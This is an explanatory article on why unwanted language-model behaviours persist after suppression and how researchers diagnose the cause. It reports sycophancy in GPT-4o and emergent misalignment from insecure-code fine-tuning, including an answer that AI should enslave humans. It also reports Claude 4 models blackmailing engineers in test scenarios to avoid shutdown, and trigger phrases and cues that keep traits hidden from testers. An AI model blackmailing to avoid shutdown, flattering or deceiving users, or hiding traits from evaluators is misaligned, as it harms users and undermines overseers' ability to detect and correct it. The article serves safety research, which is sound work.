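# When an AI's unwanted behaviour survives attempts to suppress it: how researchers work out the cause

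## What persistence means and how developers try to suppress behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often pick up behaviours that their developers did not want, such as flattering users, inventing facts or writing code with security holes. Developers try to suppress these behaviours by retraining the model, filtering its training data, instructing it to stop or editing its internal workings. A behaviour is persistent if it still occurs after such an intervention, or if it disappears and later comes back. Developers need to know why a behaviour persists because different causes call for different remedies, and the wrong remedy can make the behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

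In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

### How a model acquires a habit

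Developers first pretrain a chatbot's underlying model on an enormous collection of text, which teaches it to predict how each passage continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting what people write requires some understanding of those people, so a pretrained model can already imitate a wide range of characters. These presumably include flatterers. Developers then use post-training to shape one of these characters, the helpful assistant that users meet.

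Post-training usually has two parts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Flattery can enter at any of these stages. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery largely to the rewards. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

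### Four kinds of intervention

Retraining changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A developer who wants less flattery can run more SFT on examples of candid feedback, or change the rewards so that empty praise scores badly. The developer chooses the examples and the scores, but not how the weights change. A model trained on candid feedback about essays might therefore learn to be candid only about essays, and keep flattering people about their business plans.

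Data filtering happens earlier, before the model learns from the data. Developers remove or rewrite training examples that show the behaviour. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, describes pipelines that strip out stock phrases such as "Certainly". OpenAI used classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in the training data for its 2026 model GPT-5.6. Stock phrases are easy to filter, but a filter can miss a flattering tone that runs through thousands of answers if none looks objectionable by itself.

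An instruction changes the prompt but not the model's weights. Developers usually place it in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI used this as a stopgap for GPT-4o, changing the system prompt late on a Sunday night and beginning the full withdrawal the next day. Willison (2026) reproduced an instruction from OpenAI's coding tool Codex for GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The model's underlying tendency remains, so the behaviour may return when the instruction is missing or when a long conversation dilutes it.

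Researchers describe edits to a model's internals in terms of activations and directions. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on blocking unwanted traits during training, writes the activation at a given layer and position in the text as a vector *h* of *d* numbers. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space that researchers take to represent a concept or tendency.

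To find a direction for flattery, a researcher could record a model's activations on flattering and candid responses, average each group, and subtract the candid average from the flattering one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless responses in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Their direction consisted of 5,120 numbers, in a model with 14 billion weights.

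Once researchers have a direction *v*, scaled to length one, they can steer the model by replacing *h* with *h* + *av*, where the number *a* sets the strength and a negative *a* pushes away from the tendency. They can also ablate the direction by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which removes the part of the activation that lies along *v* and keeps the rest. Both edits act while the model runs, but researchers can also edit the weights, and those changes stay in place.

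Developers often combine these methods. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to both training techniques and system prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements ranging from pretraining data composition to RL grading. Combining methods is sensible engineering, but it makes the cause harder to identify, because if flattery falls after five simultaneous changes, nobody knows which of them mattered.

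### How deep a suppression goes

A developer who reports that a model's flattery has stopped may mean that it no longer appears on the test prompts, that it no longer appears on any prompt, that the model's internal representation of it is gone, or that its source in the training process has been removed.

Success on the tested prompts is the easiest kind to establish and the least informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, Claude's developer, dealt with a more serious behaviour. In fictional scenarios that tempted them to do wrong, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses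 also reasoned about ethics, it fell to about 3%. However, training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on a separate, broader audit by as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Users care whether a behaviour is suppressed on all prompts, but no finite test can confirm this. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 examples in which a short trigger phrase preceded the question and the answer displayed a bad trait, and on 500 in which the trigger was absent and the answer was fine. When the trait was sycophancy, the model scored close to normal on ordinary questions but became strongly sycophantic when the trigger appeared,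 so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed it.

Su and colleagues distinguish a model's character, the lasting disposition it has learned, from its persona, the part of that disposition that shows in a given conversation. Suppression in the internal representation concerns the character. The model can keep the concept of flattery, which it needs to recognise a flatterer in a novel or warn a user about one, but the concept should no longer influence the model's own answers.

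Suppressing a behaviour at its source matters for future models as well as the current one. If a developer edits flattery out of a model completely but keeps the reward signal that favoured agreeable answers, the next model will probably flatter again. However, correcting the reward signal does not change a model that has already finished training.

### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the research on persistence builds on an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security vulnerabilities that the user had not asked for. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, against 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical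 thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for this broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, but on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance the rate was 6%, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

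In the control runs, models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither did models trained on insecure code when the request presented it as teaching material. The vulnerable code was nearly the same with or without the teaching context, so the code alone cannot explain the misalignment. A natural reading is that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would slip vulnerabilities into a stranger's program. However, the contrast may not hold for every model. When Nadaf trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same two insecure-code datasets, the versions trained on teaching material gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the versions trained on plain insecure code. If anything, this reverses the original contrast.

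Researchers now use models of this sort as "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models deliberately given a known flaw. If a method for finding causes fails on a flaw the researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it on a flaw nobody understands. However, a planted flaw may be easier to remove than one that developed over months of training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce measured misalignment to 0% in a model that insecure code had misaligned. Few developers would expect to remove a naturally occurring flaw with so few examples. Even with a score of zero on the usual questions, the misalignment might return on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

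### Six explanations of persistence

If a model still flatters its users after an intervention, it helps to distinguish six possible explanations, though more than one may be true.

The behaviour may have one robust cause that the intervention affected but did not remove. For example, a general tendency to please could produce praise, easy agreement and reluctance to correct mistakes, and training against praise might barely weaken it. Emergent misalignment offers some evidence that such broad causes exist. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports had learned very similar directions (their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeded 0.8), and that removing a single direction made models trained on different datasets behave well again. Nadaf's results suggest that such a tendency can be hard to edit out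 of the weights after training. Three edits left it in place, and after the most precise one, about 97% of the underlying pattern formed again inside the region the edit had cleared.

There may instead be redundant causes, each able to produce the behaviour without the others. A model might flatter both because pretraining taught it to imitate polite conversation and because RL rewarded agreement. Removing either cause alone would then change little, and a researcher who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a different situation, in which changes that had looked beneficial individually may have made the model sycophantic when combined. If causes only work together, removing one may be enough. It can also be hard to tell how many causes there are. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control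 Emergent Misalignment*, identified ten internal features that could each induce misalignment in GPT-4o when strengthened, but these might be ten separate causes or ten aspects of the same one.

Sometimes a behaviour persists because the intervention never changed what produces it. Nadaf provides an unusually clear example. When he removed a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, 0.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the edit. When he instead removed the same directions from the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights, the rate hardly changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the edit). Someone who had tried only the second edit could have concluded that the directions were irrelevant. The first edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and all the results come from one model.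 Still, they show why a failed intervention needs a target check, which is a separate test of whether it changed what it was supposed to change.

The intervention may instead have worked only in the contexts that developers trained on and tested. Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for Claude's blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the blackmail scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. They found that adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the tools were of no use there. Similarly, a test for flattery that uses only poems and essays could miss the behaviour if users mostly ask about their health or their marriages.

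Unwanted behaviour may also persist because training keeps reintroducing its cause. Developers often reuse rollouts, the responses a model generates, as training data for later models. If the rewards favour flattering answers, some of these will end up among the SFT examples for the next model, which will then be more inclined to flatter even before its own RL begins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the creature metaphors Codex's instruction forbade came from small incentives in training, and that the habit had grown over several generations of models.

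Finally, the developers may have misdescribed the behaviour. A model that agrees with a user's false claim about history may be mistaken about the facts rather than sycophantic. Developers can check by asking the same question without revealing the user's opinion. If the answer is still wrong, the model was not deferring to the user, and training against flattery will not correct it. The model's motive is also in doubt in the blackmail case. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories tend to go, rather than scheming to survive. The misconduct was considerably more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would be surprising if the model were protecting itself.

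## What a failed suppression can and cannot show

If a behaviour survives an attempt to remove it, that alone does not show that it has a deep cause. Suppose a developer retrains a model on examples of candid feedback and the model still flatters its users. Concluding that flattery belongs to the model's lasting character assumes that the retraining changed whatever produces the flattery, which the result does not show. If the retraining changed something else, the flattery would have continued however shallow its cause.

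### What persistence alone is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much the missing premise matters. Let R be the hypothesis that the behaviour has a robust cause, which the intervention reached but did not remove. Let M be the hypothesis that the intervention missed its target. For any evidence E, the odds form of the rule is:

P(R given E) / P(M given E) = P(R) / P(M) × P(E given R) / P(E given M)

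The left side is the odds after the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more strongly one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other does.

In an illustrative example, a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 for R, a robust cause, and 0.8 for M, or odds of 1 to 4. Under either hypothesis, the behaviour has a 0.9 probability of persisting through suppression. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the failed suppression leaves the odds at 1 to 4 and does not help the researcher choose between the hypotheses.

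Persistence can still seem informative to a researcher who attends only to R, because it counts against a third possibility, that the behaviour had an ordinary cause and the intervention removed it. Suppose that before the intervention the researcher gave this third possibility a probability of 0.5, R 0.1 and M 0.4, and thought the behaviour would persist only 5% of the time if its cause was gone. When the behaviour persists, the probability of R nearly doubles, to about 0.19. But the probability of M also nearly doubles, to about 0.76, so M remains four times as probable as R.

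A target check can help separate R from M if its result is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an intervention would pass the check with probability 0.8 under R and 0.1 under M. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which changes the odds of R from 1 to 4 into 2 to 1 and raises the probability of a robust cause from 0.2 to about 0.67. A failed check would lower it from 0.2 to about 0.05.

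The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. A researcher who began with only 0.05 for a robust cause would reach about 0.30 after the same pass. The figure of 0.1 for a pass under M also assumes that the developer targeted a component that contributes to the behaviour. An intervention can change what the developer meant to change and still fail to suppress the behaviour, because that component had nothing to do with it. If this is a serious possibility, the chance of a pass under M might be 0.4, and a pass would then raise the probability of R only to about 0.33. A pass is also consistent with redundant causes, since the intervention may have removed one and left another.

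### Which assumption failed

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, described the general form of this problem in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains his argument that scientists can test hypotheses only in groups, because a hypothesis alone predicts nothing without assumptions about instruments and surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

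Astronomers have traced failed predictions to a mistaken assumption in one case and to the theory itself in another. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but Vulcan did not exist and the fault lay in Newton's theory.

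The prediction that candid examples will stop a model's flattery also rests on a group of assumptions: that the old examples caused the flattery, that the new ones outweighed them, that nothing else produces it, and that the test measures flattery rather than, say, ordinary politeness. If the flattery continues, at least one of these is wrong. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, argue that logic alone cannot identify which one, and that scientists identify it using additional information about the system under test. A target check is a way to collect that information.

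The check depends on the intervention. After filtering, developers can have people read a random sample of the remaining data and count the flattering answers. After changing a reward, they can score pairs of flattering and candid answers and see whether the candid ones now get higher scores. For an instruction, they can confirm that it was in the prompt the model received, and for an edit to a direction, they can measure whether activations still vary along it. The measurement has to be separate from the behaviour itself, because treating continued flattery as proof that the reward is still wrong assumes the cause that developers are trying to find.

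### Two causes that are each enough

Redundant causes can mislead a researcher even when every intervention suppresses the cause it targets. Suppose again that a model flatters users both because it imitates polite conversation (cause A) and because it has learned to prefer agreement (cause B). A alone would produce flattery in 90% of responses and B alone in 80%, and they act independently. With both present, a response contains no flattery only if both causes fail to produce it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the baseline rate of flattery is 98%.

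Removing A alone lowers the rate of the behaviour from 98% to 80%, and removing B alone lowers it to 90%. Removing both lowers it to 0%, a fall of 98 points, although the separate falls of 18 and 8 points add up to only 26. Researchers might miss B's effect, because with 50 responses in each condition, a fall of 8 points is four responses, which could easily be chance.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this error to the counterfactual idea of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would have shattered with only one of the rocks, so removing one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause. Mueller argues that single ablations in neural networks can miss causes in the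 same way. They can also miss a backup component that becomes active only when another is removed, a form of self-repair.

One remedy is to add causes as well as remove them. In the example, removing A from the intact model lowered flattery by only 18 points, but restoring A alone after removing both causes raises it from 0% to 90%. A fair measure of each cause's contribution might be the average of its two effects, which is 54 points for A and 44 for B. These add up to 98. Another remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component and exceeds a million for 20 components. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a reasonable compromise.

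It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Mueller wrote, nobody had shown a case in a large language model of several components that were active at the same time and truly interchangeable. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The example above lies between these extremes, because each removal has an effect, but a misleadingly small one.

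Training data may provide a better case. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by another Gemini model, and it learned to doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers to them with other models' answers removed the doubt. Apparently, the other examples were enough to produce the doubt unless something in the data taught the model otherwise.

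### Surviving several interventions

A behaviour that has survived new examples, a new reward, a filter and an instruction seems to have a more robust cause than one that has survived a single attempt. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) gives the classic defence of this reasoning. Scientists trust a result more when they reach it by several independent methods, because all the methods would have to fail for the result to be wrong. If *m* methods fail independently, each with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *p* to the power *m*, which shrinks quickly as *m* grows.

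How much evidence repeated failures provide depends mostly on whether the interventions fail independently. Suppose that a behaviour has either a robust cause, with probability 0.2, that would survive every intervention, or an ordinary cause that any of four interventions would remove if the intervention reached it. Each intervention has an even chance of missing an ordinary cause. If the misses are independent, an ordinary cause survives all four interventions with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so the behaviour's survival raises the probability of a robust cause from 0.2 to 0.8. But if the interventions share a flaw, so that either all of them miss or none does, an ordinary cause survives half the time, and the probability of a robust cause rises only to 0.33. The first failure alone would have raised it to 0.33, so the other three add no evidence.

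Shared flaws are easy to overlook. Wimsatt's main example concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Biologists with differing sympathies had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of the models predicted that it would rarely matter. But when Michael Wade tested the question on laboratory populations of flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade then found that every model made at least three of the same five assumptions, and that five models made all of them. Each assumption was biologically unrealistic and biased the models against group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

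Developers often generate the training examples, the filter and the test from the same short description of a behaviour. If the description covers only praise for essays, then new examples, a new reward and a new filter can all miss flattery about business plans. Using different methods does not make their failures independent. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that, in science generally, lines of evidence that depend on different materials or theories may still lack the probabilistic independence that an argument based on them requires.

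Interventions that appear to succeed can also share a flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the bad examples that asks for or permits the bad behaviour so that the model does not generalise it. All three reduced or eliminated misalignment on the standard questions, but the models still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the bad training data. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, even the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A developer who saw clean results from all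 three remedies would have been relying on the same set of questions each time.

Full independence may be too strict a requirement, however. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, notes that scientists often learn from experiments that share most of their possible flaws. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He then tried the pollen of other plants, and later powdered minerals, and saw the same motion. A shared flaw could have misled him in all these experiments, but each was still worth doing. The other pollens ruled out an explanation based on the shape of the first, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. On Schupbach's account, a further test adds support if it can eliminate a rival explanation that the earlier tests left standing. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this account has limits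 when the agreement is among theoretical models, but interventions on a trained network are closer to Brown's experiments.

For someone investigating flattery, this rule is more practical than asking for independence in general. If retraining on a thousand candid reviews of essays has failed, retraining on another thousand will rule out very little. Retraining on candid medical and business advice can rule out the possibility that the first run taught the model to be candid only about essays. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds a qualification: overlapping evidence can raise confidence by a step, but high confidence requires showing that the assumptions which might be false are independent. A developer who wants to call a behaviour ineradicable needs to show that independence.

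### Why success does not identify the cause

If the flattery does stop, the developer still may not know what caused it. An instruction to be blunt can reduce flattery that came from pretraining, SFT examples or a reward, so its success doesn't show which one was the cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that learned from its training data to reject true statements as false. Removing examples in which the assistant rejected false claims reduced the problem, and so did adding examples in which it accepted true ones. Both remedies presumably corrected the same imbalance, but a researcher who had tried only the second could not have told which examples were responsible.

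The most effective remedy for a behaviour may not reveal its cause, which is clearest when researchers plant the cause themselves. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers altered a small part of a model's training data to teach it an undesirable trait. They then tried changing the reward, steering the model's activations during training, inoculation prompting and filtering out individual tokens. In general, these methods substantially reduced the trait. Filtering was less reliable than the others for broad, diffuse traits, although it was the only method that removed the planted source. Anyone who inferred the cause from the most effective remedy would have looked for it somewhere other than the data.

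Mueller notes earlier findings that the components with the largest measured causal role are not the best places to edit a model. If editing one layer stops a behaviour, that layer is a good place to block it, but the behaviour may originate elsewhere.

An intervention can also stop a behaviour without removing what produces it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to inspect completely, which compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained the network to stop reporting one feature while keeping the compressing part fixed. The suppressed output then scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring only the bias, a constant the network adds before computing that output, raised the score to 0.815. The information was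 still in the network after suppression, but below the threshold at which the output responds.

In Samanta and colleagues' toy network, another edit also made the silent output larger, but it scored 0.159 because the output responded more strongly when the feature was absent. Researchers therefore have to test an apparent recovery on cases where the behaviour should not appear. When Samanta and colleagues let the compressing part change, training only the other 15 outputs could weaken the suppressed feature's internal contribution. A representation can thus fade as a side effect of training aimed at something else, and a developer working on that feature at the time might wrongly conclude that their own work caused the change. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

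### What each explanation predicts

Both failure and success are consistent with several explanations, so researchers have to look for situations in which those explanations predict different behaviour. For example, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, placed two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end. A sandy floor always meant that the reward was on the left, and a grass floor meant that it was on the right. Both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there, but watching them in this maze, for however long, could not show whether they were following the reward or the floor. The researchers then moved the reward independently of the floor. One agent still went to a reward on the left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, because it had been following the floor.

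The table below applies this reasoning to the six explanations of persistence. Each column is a test:

- *Changed prompts* vary the wording, the subject and any cues that resemble the training data.
- *Retraining speed* is the number of examples needed to bring a suppressed behaviour back, compared with a model that never had it.
- A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, here the unwanted tendency, from a model's activations.
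- *Ablation* removes a suspected internal component while the model runs.
- A *data swap* replaces the responses to some training prompts with another model's responses, and then repeats the training.
- A *clarified instruction* states exactly what the user wants, in case the model has misunderstood the task rather than pursued a goal of its own.

The entries are tendencies, and some tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A positive reading therefore does not show that the model uses the information. A negative reading is not conclusive either. In one of Samanta and colleagues' experiments, a simple probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance, yet they report that more flexible predictors could still detect traces of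 a suppressed feature.

A test helps distinguish two explanations to the extent that they differ on how likely each result is. For example, if removing one component has little effect, the behaviour may have redundant causes or the developers may have misdescribed it. Repeating the same removal will not distinguish these explanations, but removing several suspected components together might.

| Explanation | Changed prompts | Retraining speed | Probe | Ablation | Data swap | Clarified instruction |
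|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robust cause | Behaviour appears on many kinds of prompt | Returns quickly | Signal weaker but present | Removing the shared component reduces every form of the behaviour | Falls gradually as more responses are swapped | Some reduction while the instruction is present |
| Redundant causes | Appears widely, perhaps in different forms | Returns quickly through the remaining cause | One signal gone, another present | Single removals do little, joint removal does much | Swapping one source does little, swapping all removes it | Some reduction while the instruction is present |
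| Missed target | Same pattern as before the intervention | Little or nothing to relearn | Signal unchanged | Removing the actual cause stops it | Swapping the actual source removes it | No distinctive prediction |
| Suppressed only in tested contexts | Absent on familiar prompts, present with training cues | Returns quickly on familiar prompts | Signal appears mainly with the cues | Removal matters mainly on prompts with the cues | Swapping the examples that carry the cues removes it | May fail when the cues are present |
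| Reintroduced by training | Absent after the intervention, widespread after the next training run | Slow, unless the new data contain the cause | Signal disappears, then returns with the next run | Works on the current model but not its successor | Swapping the reused rollouts prevents its return | Helps only while the instruction is present |
| Misdescribed behaviour | Varies with something the description left out | No distinctive prediction | Signal for the supposed trait absent when the behaviour occurs | Removing the supposed trait changes little | Swapping examples of the supposed trait changes little | Large reduction if the model had misread the task |

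## Testing whether a behaviour is gone or only hidden from the usual tests

Changing the prompts is the easiest way to start working out why a behaviour persists, because a model that has stopped flattering users only in familiar contexts may do it again when a prompt resembles the examples that taught it to flatter. Researchers have studied this kind of relapse most closely in models with emergent misalignment, where Dubiński and colleagues call it conditional misalignment. They found that prompts resembling the training data bring back more than the narrow habit the model learned from it. A model trained on insecure code may give harmful advice or deceive the user about subjects unrelated to code when the prompt looks like a coding task.

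### Building matched prompts

A matched pair is two prompts that ask the same question and differ only in one cue. To choose the cue, researchers look for something that the bad training examples share and the rest of the data lacks, such as a topic, a template or a required output format. Suppose most of the flattering examples came from one supplier, whose prompts all opened with a greeting and the user's first name. The developer could ask the same questions about essays, business plans and medical worries with and without that opening, and compare how often the model flatters.

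Dubiński and colleagues created a dataset with an unusually clear cue, in which a recipe was poisonous if and only if it contained fish or seafood. They used a language model to write poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes (one put crushed oleander leaves on baked cod) and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

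The researchers took the eight standard questions from the insecure-code experiment and wrote a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. For example, they changed a user bored on a road trip to one bored on a fishing trip. None of the questions asked for a recipe. When 20% of its training recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to the fishing-trip question, 4.3% of the time to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about guests for a seafood dinner party. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a developer would not have found the problem with that test either. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

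A cue can also change the question itself. Any model might mention smuggling if a user asks about quick money at sea. Researchers therefore need to put both versions to a control model as well, such as the original model or one fine-tuned on a harmless version of the data. If T is the rate of misbehaviour in the model under test and C is the rate in the control, the effect of interest is:

(T with cue − T without cue) − (C with cue − C without cue)

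Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested as teaching material. Dubiński and colleagues retested this result by wrapping the standard questions in text about preparing materials for a class. With the wrapper, the rate of misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while control models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without it. In GPT-4o, the rate with the wrapper was only 0.3%. The teaching context in the training data seems to have prevented nearly all the misalignment in GPT-4o, but to have left some in GPT-4.1 that appeared only with the wrapper.

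### How many answers to collect

A measured rate of zero means little unless the number of answers tested is also reported. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each answer, the chance of getting *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 100 clean answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 2,400 it could be about 0.13%. By the same formula, a tester needs about 750 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.4% of answers.

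Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, usually from each of three separately trained copies of a model. The 8.7% on the fishing-trip question is therefore about 26 misaligned answers out of 300, compared with none on the generic version. If the cue made no difference, each misaligned answer would be equally likely to come from either version, and all 26 would come from the same one about once in 30 million tries. The 1.4% for the dinner party is weak evidence on its own, because it is only about four answers, which would all come from the same version one time in eight.

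These calculations treat the answers as independent, but answers from the same copy share whatever that copy happened to learn. In one of the team's other experiments, the same system prompt brought out an unwanted persona in 0% of answers from some copies and 90% from others. Sampling thousands more answers from one copy would not reveal this variation, so training more copies is often better.

Researchers can use a bootstrap to include the variation between trained copies in their margin of error. They draw copies at random, with replacement, from the ones they trained and recalculate the rate. They repeat this many times and report the range that covers 95% of the results. With three copies there are only ten different combinations to draw, so the range is rough.

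### Diluting the bad data

Apart from the poison, the fish recipes looked much like the safe ones. Dubiński and colleagues also diluted insecure code with quite different data: ordinary user requests with helpful answers from GPT-4.1. This is the experiment in which a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string exposed misalignment in GPT-4o that the standard questions had missed. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. Without the prompt, its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 2.1% in every mixture containing up to 90% insecure code, but with the prompt it reached 31.2% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure.

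Diluting the insecure code in the training data did little to reduce the misalignment that appeared with the cue. Cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered the misalignment rate under the coding-style prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3% in GPT-4o, and from 43.3% to 31.2% in GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. A developer who filters out three-quarters of the bad examples therefore cannot assume that misalignment will fall by as much. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this in GPT-4o. When only 5% of the training data was malicious, an internal "toxic persona" feature became more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

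Averages can hide odd results on individual questions. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, its rate of misaligned answers under the coding-style prompt sometimes fell as the amount of insecure code in its training data rose. Dubiński's team trained six copies of the model instead of three for several of the mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A tester who relied on that question alone could have concluded that extra bad data made the model safer.

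The team found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, after training it on a diluted dataset of bad security advice. The cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner. Few testers would think to try such an innocent phrase without seeing the training data. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone can search all possible cues. They suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, or using tools such as SURF (from *Chunky Post-Training*), which uses the structure of the post-training data to look for unintended behaviours.

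### Training on good data afterwards

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They retrained a misaligned GPT-4o model on 120 examples of secure code, and also tried a similar amount of correct health advice. The health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate of misaligned answers on 44 generic prompts to 0.5%. They concluded that a few hundred good examples are enough to restore alignment.

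Dubiński and colleagues used far more good data and still found some misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the generic questions, but under the coding-style system prompt the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also still gave some misaligned answers when the cue was present, even after about 43,000 examples.

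Both results can be true because the two teams tested different prompts. They agree that on generic prompts, good data removes nearly all the misalignment. The coding-style prompt reveals what remains, which is little after 10,000 examples. Three copies of the model each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the cue. Those answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. This is much weaker evidence of hidden misalignment than the 22.3% that remained after dilution. Still, at a rate of 0.41%, a million prompts of this kind would produce about 4,000 misaligned answers.

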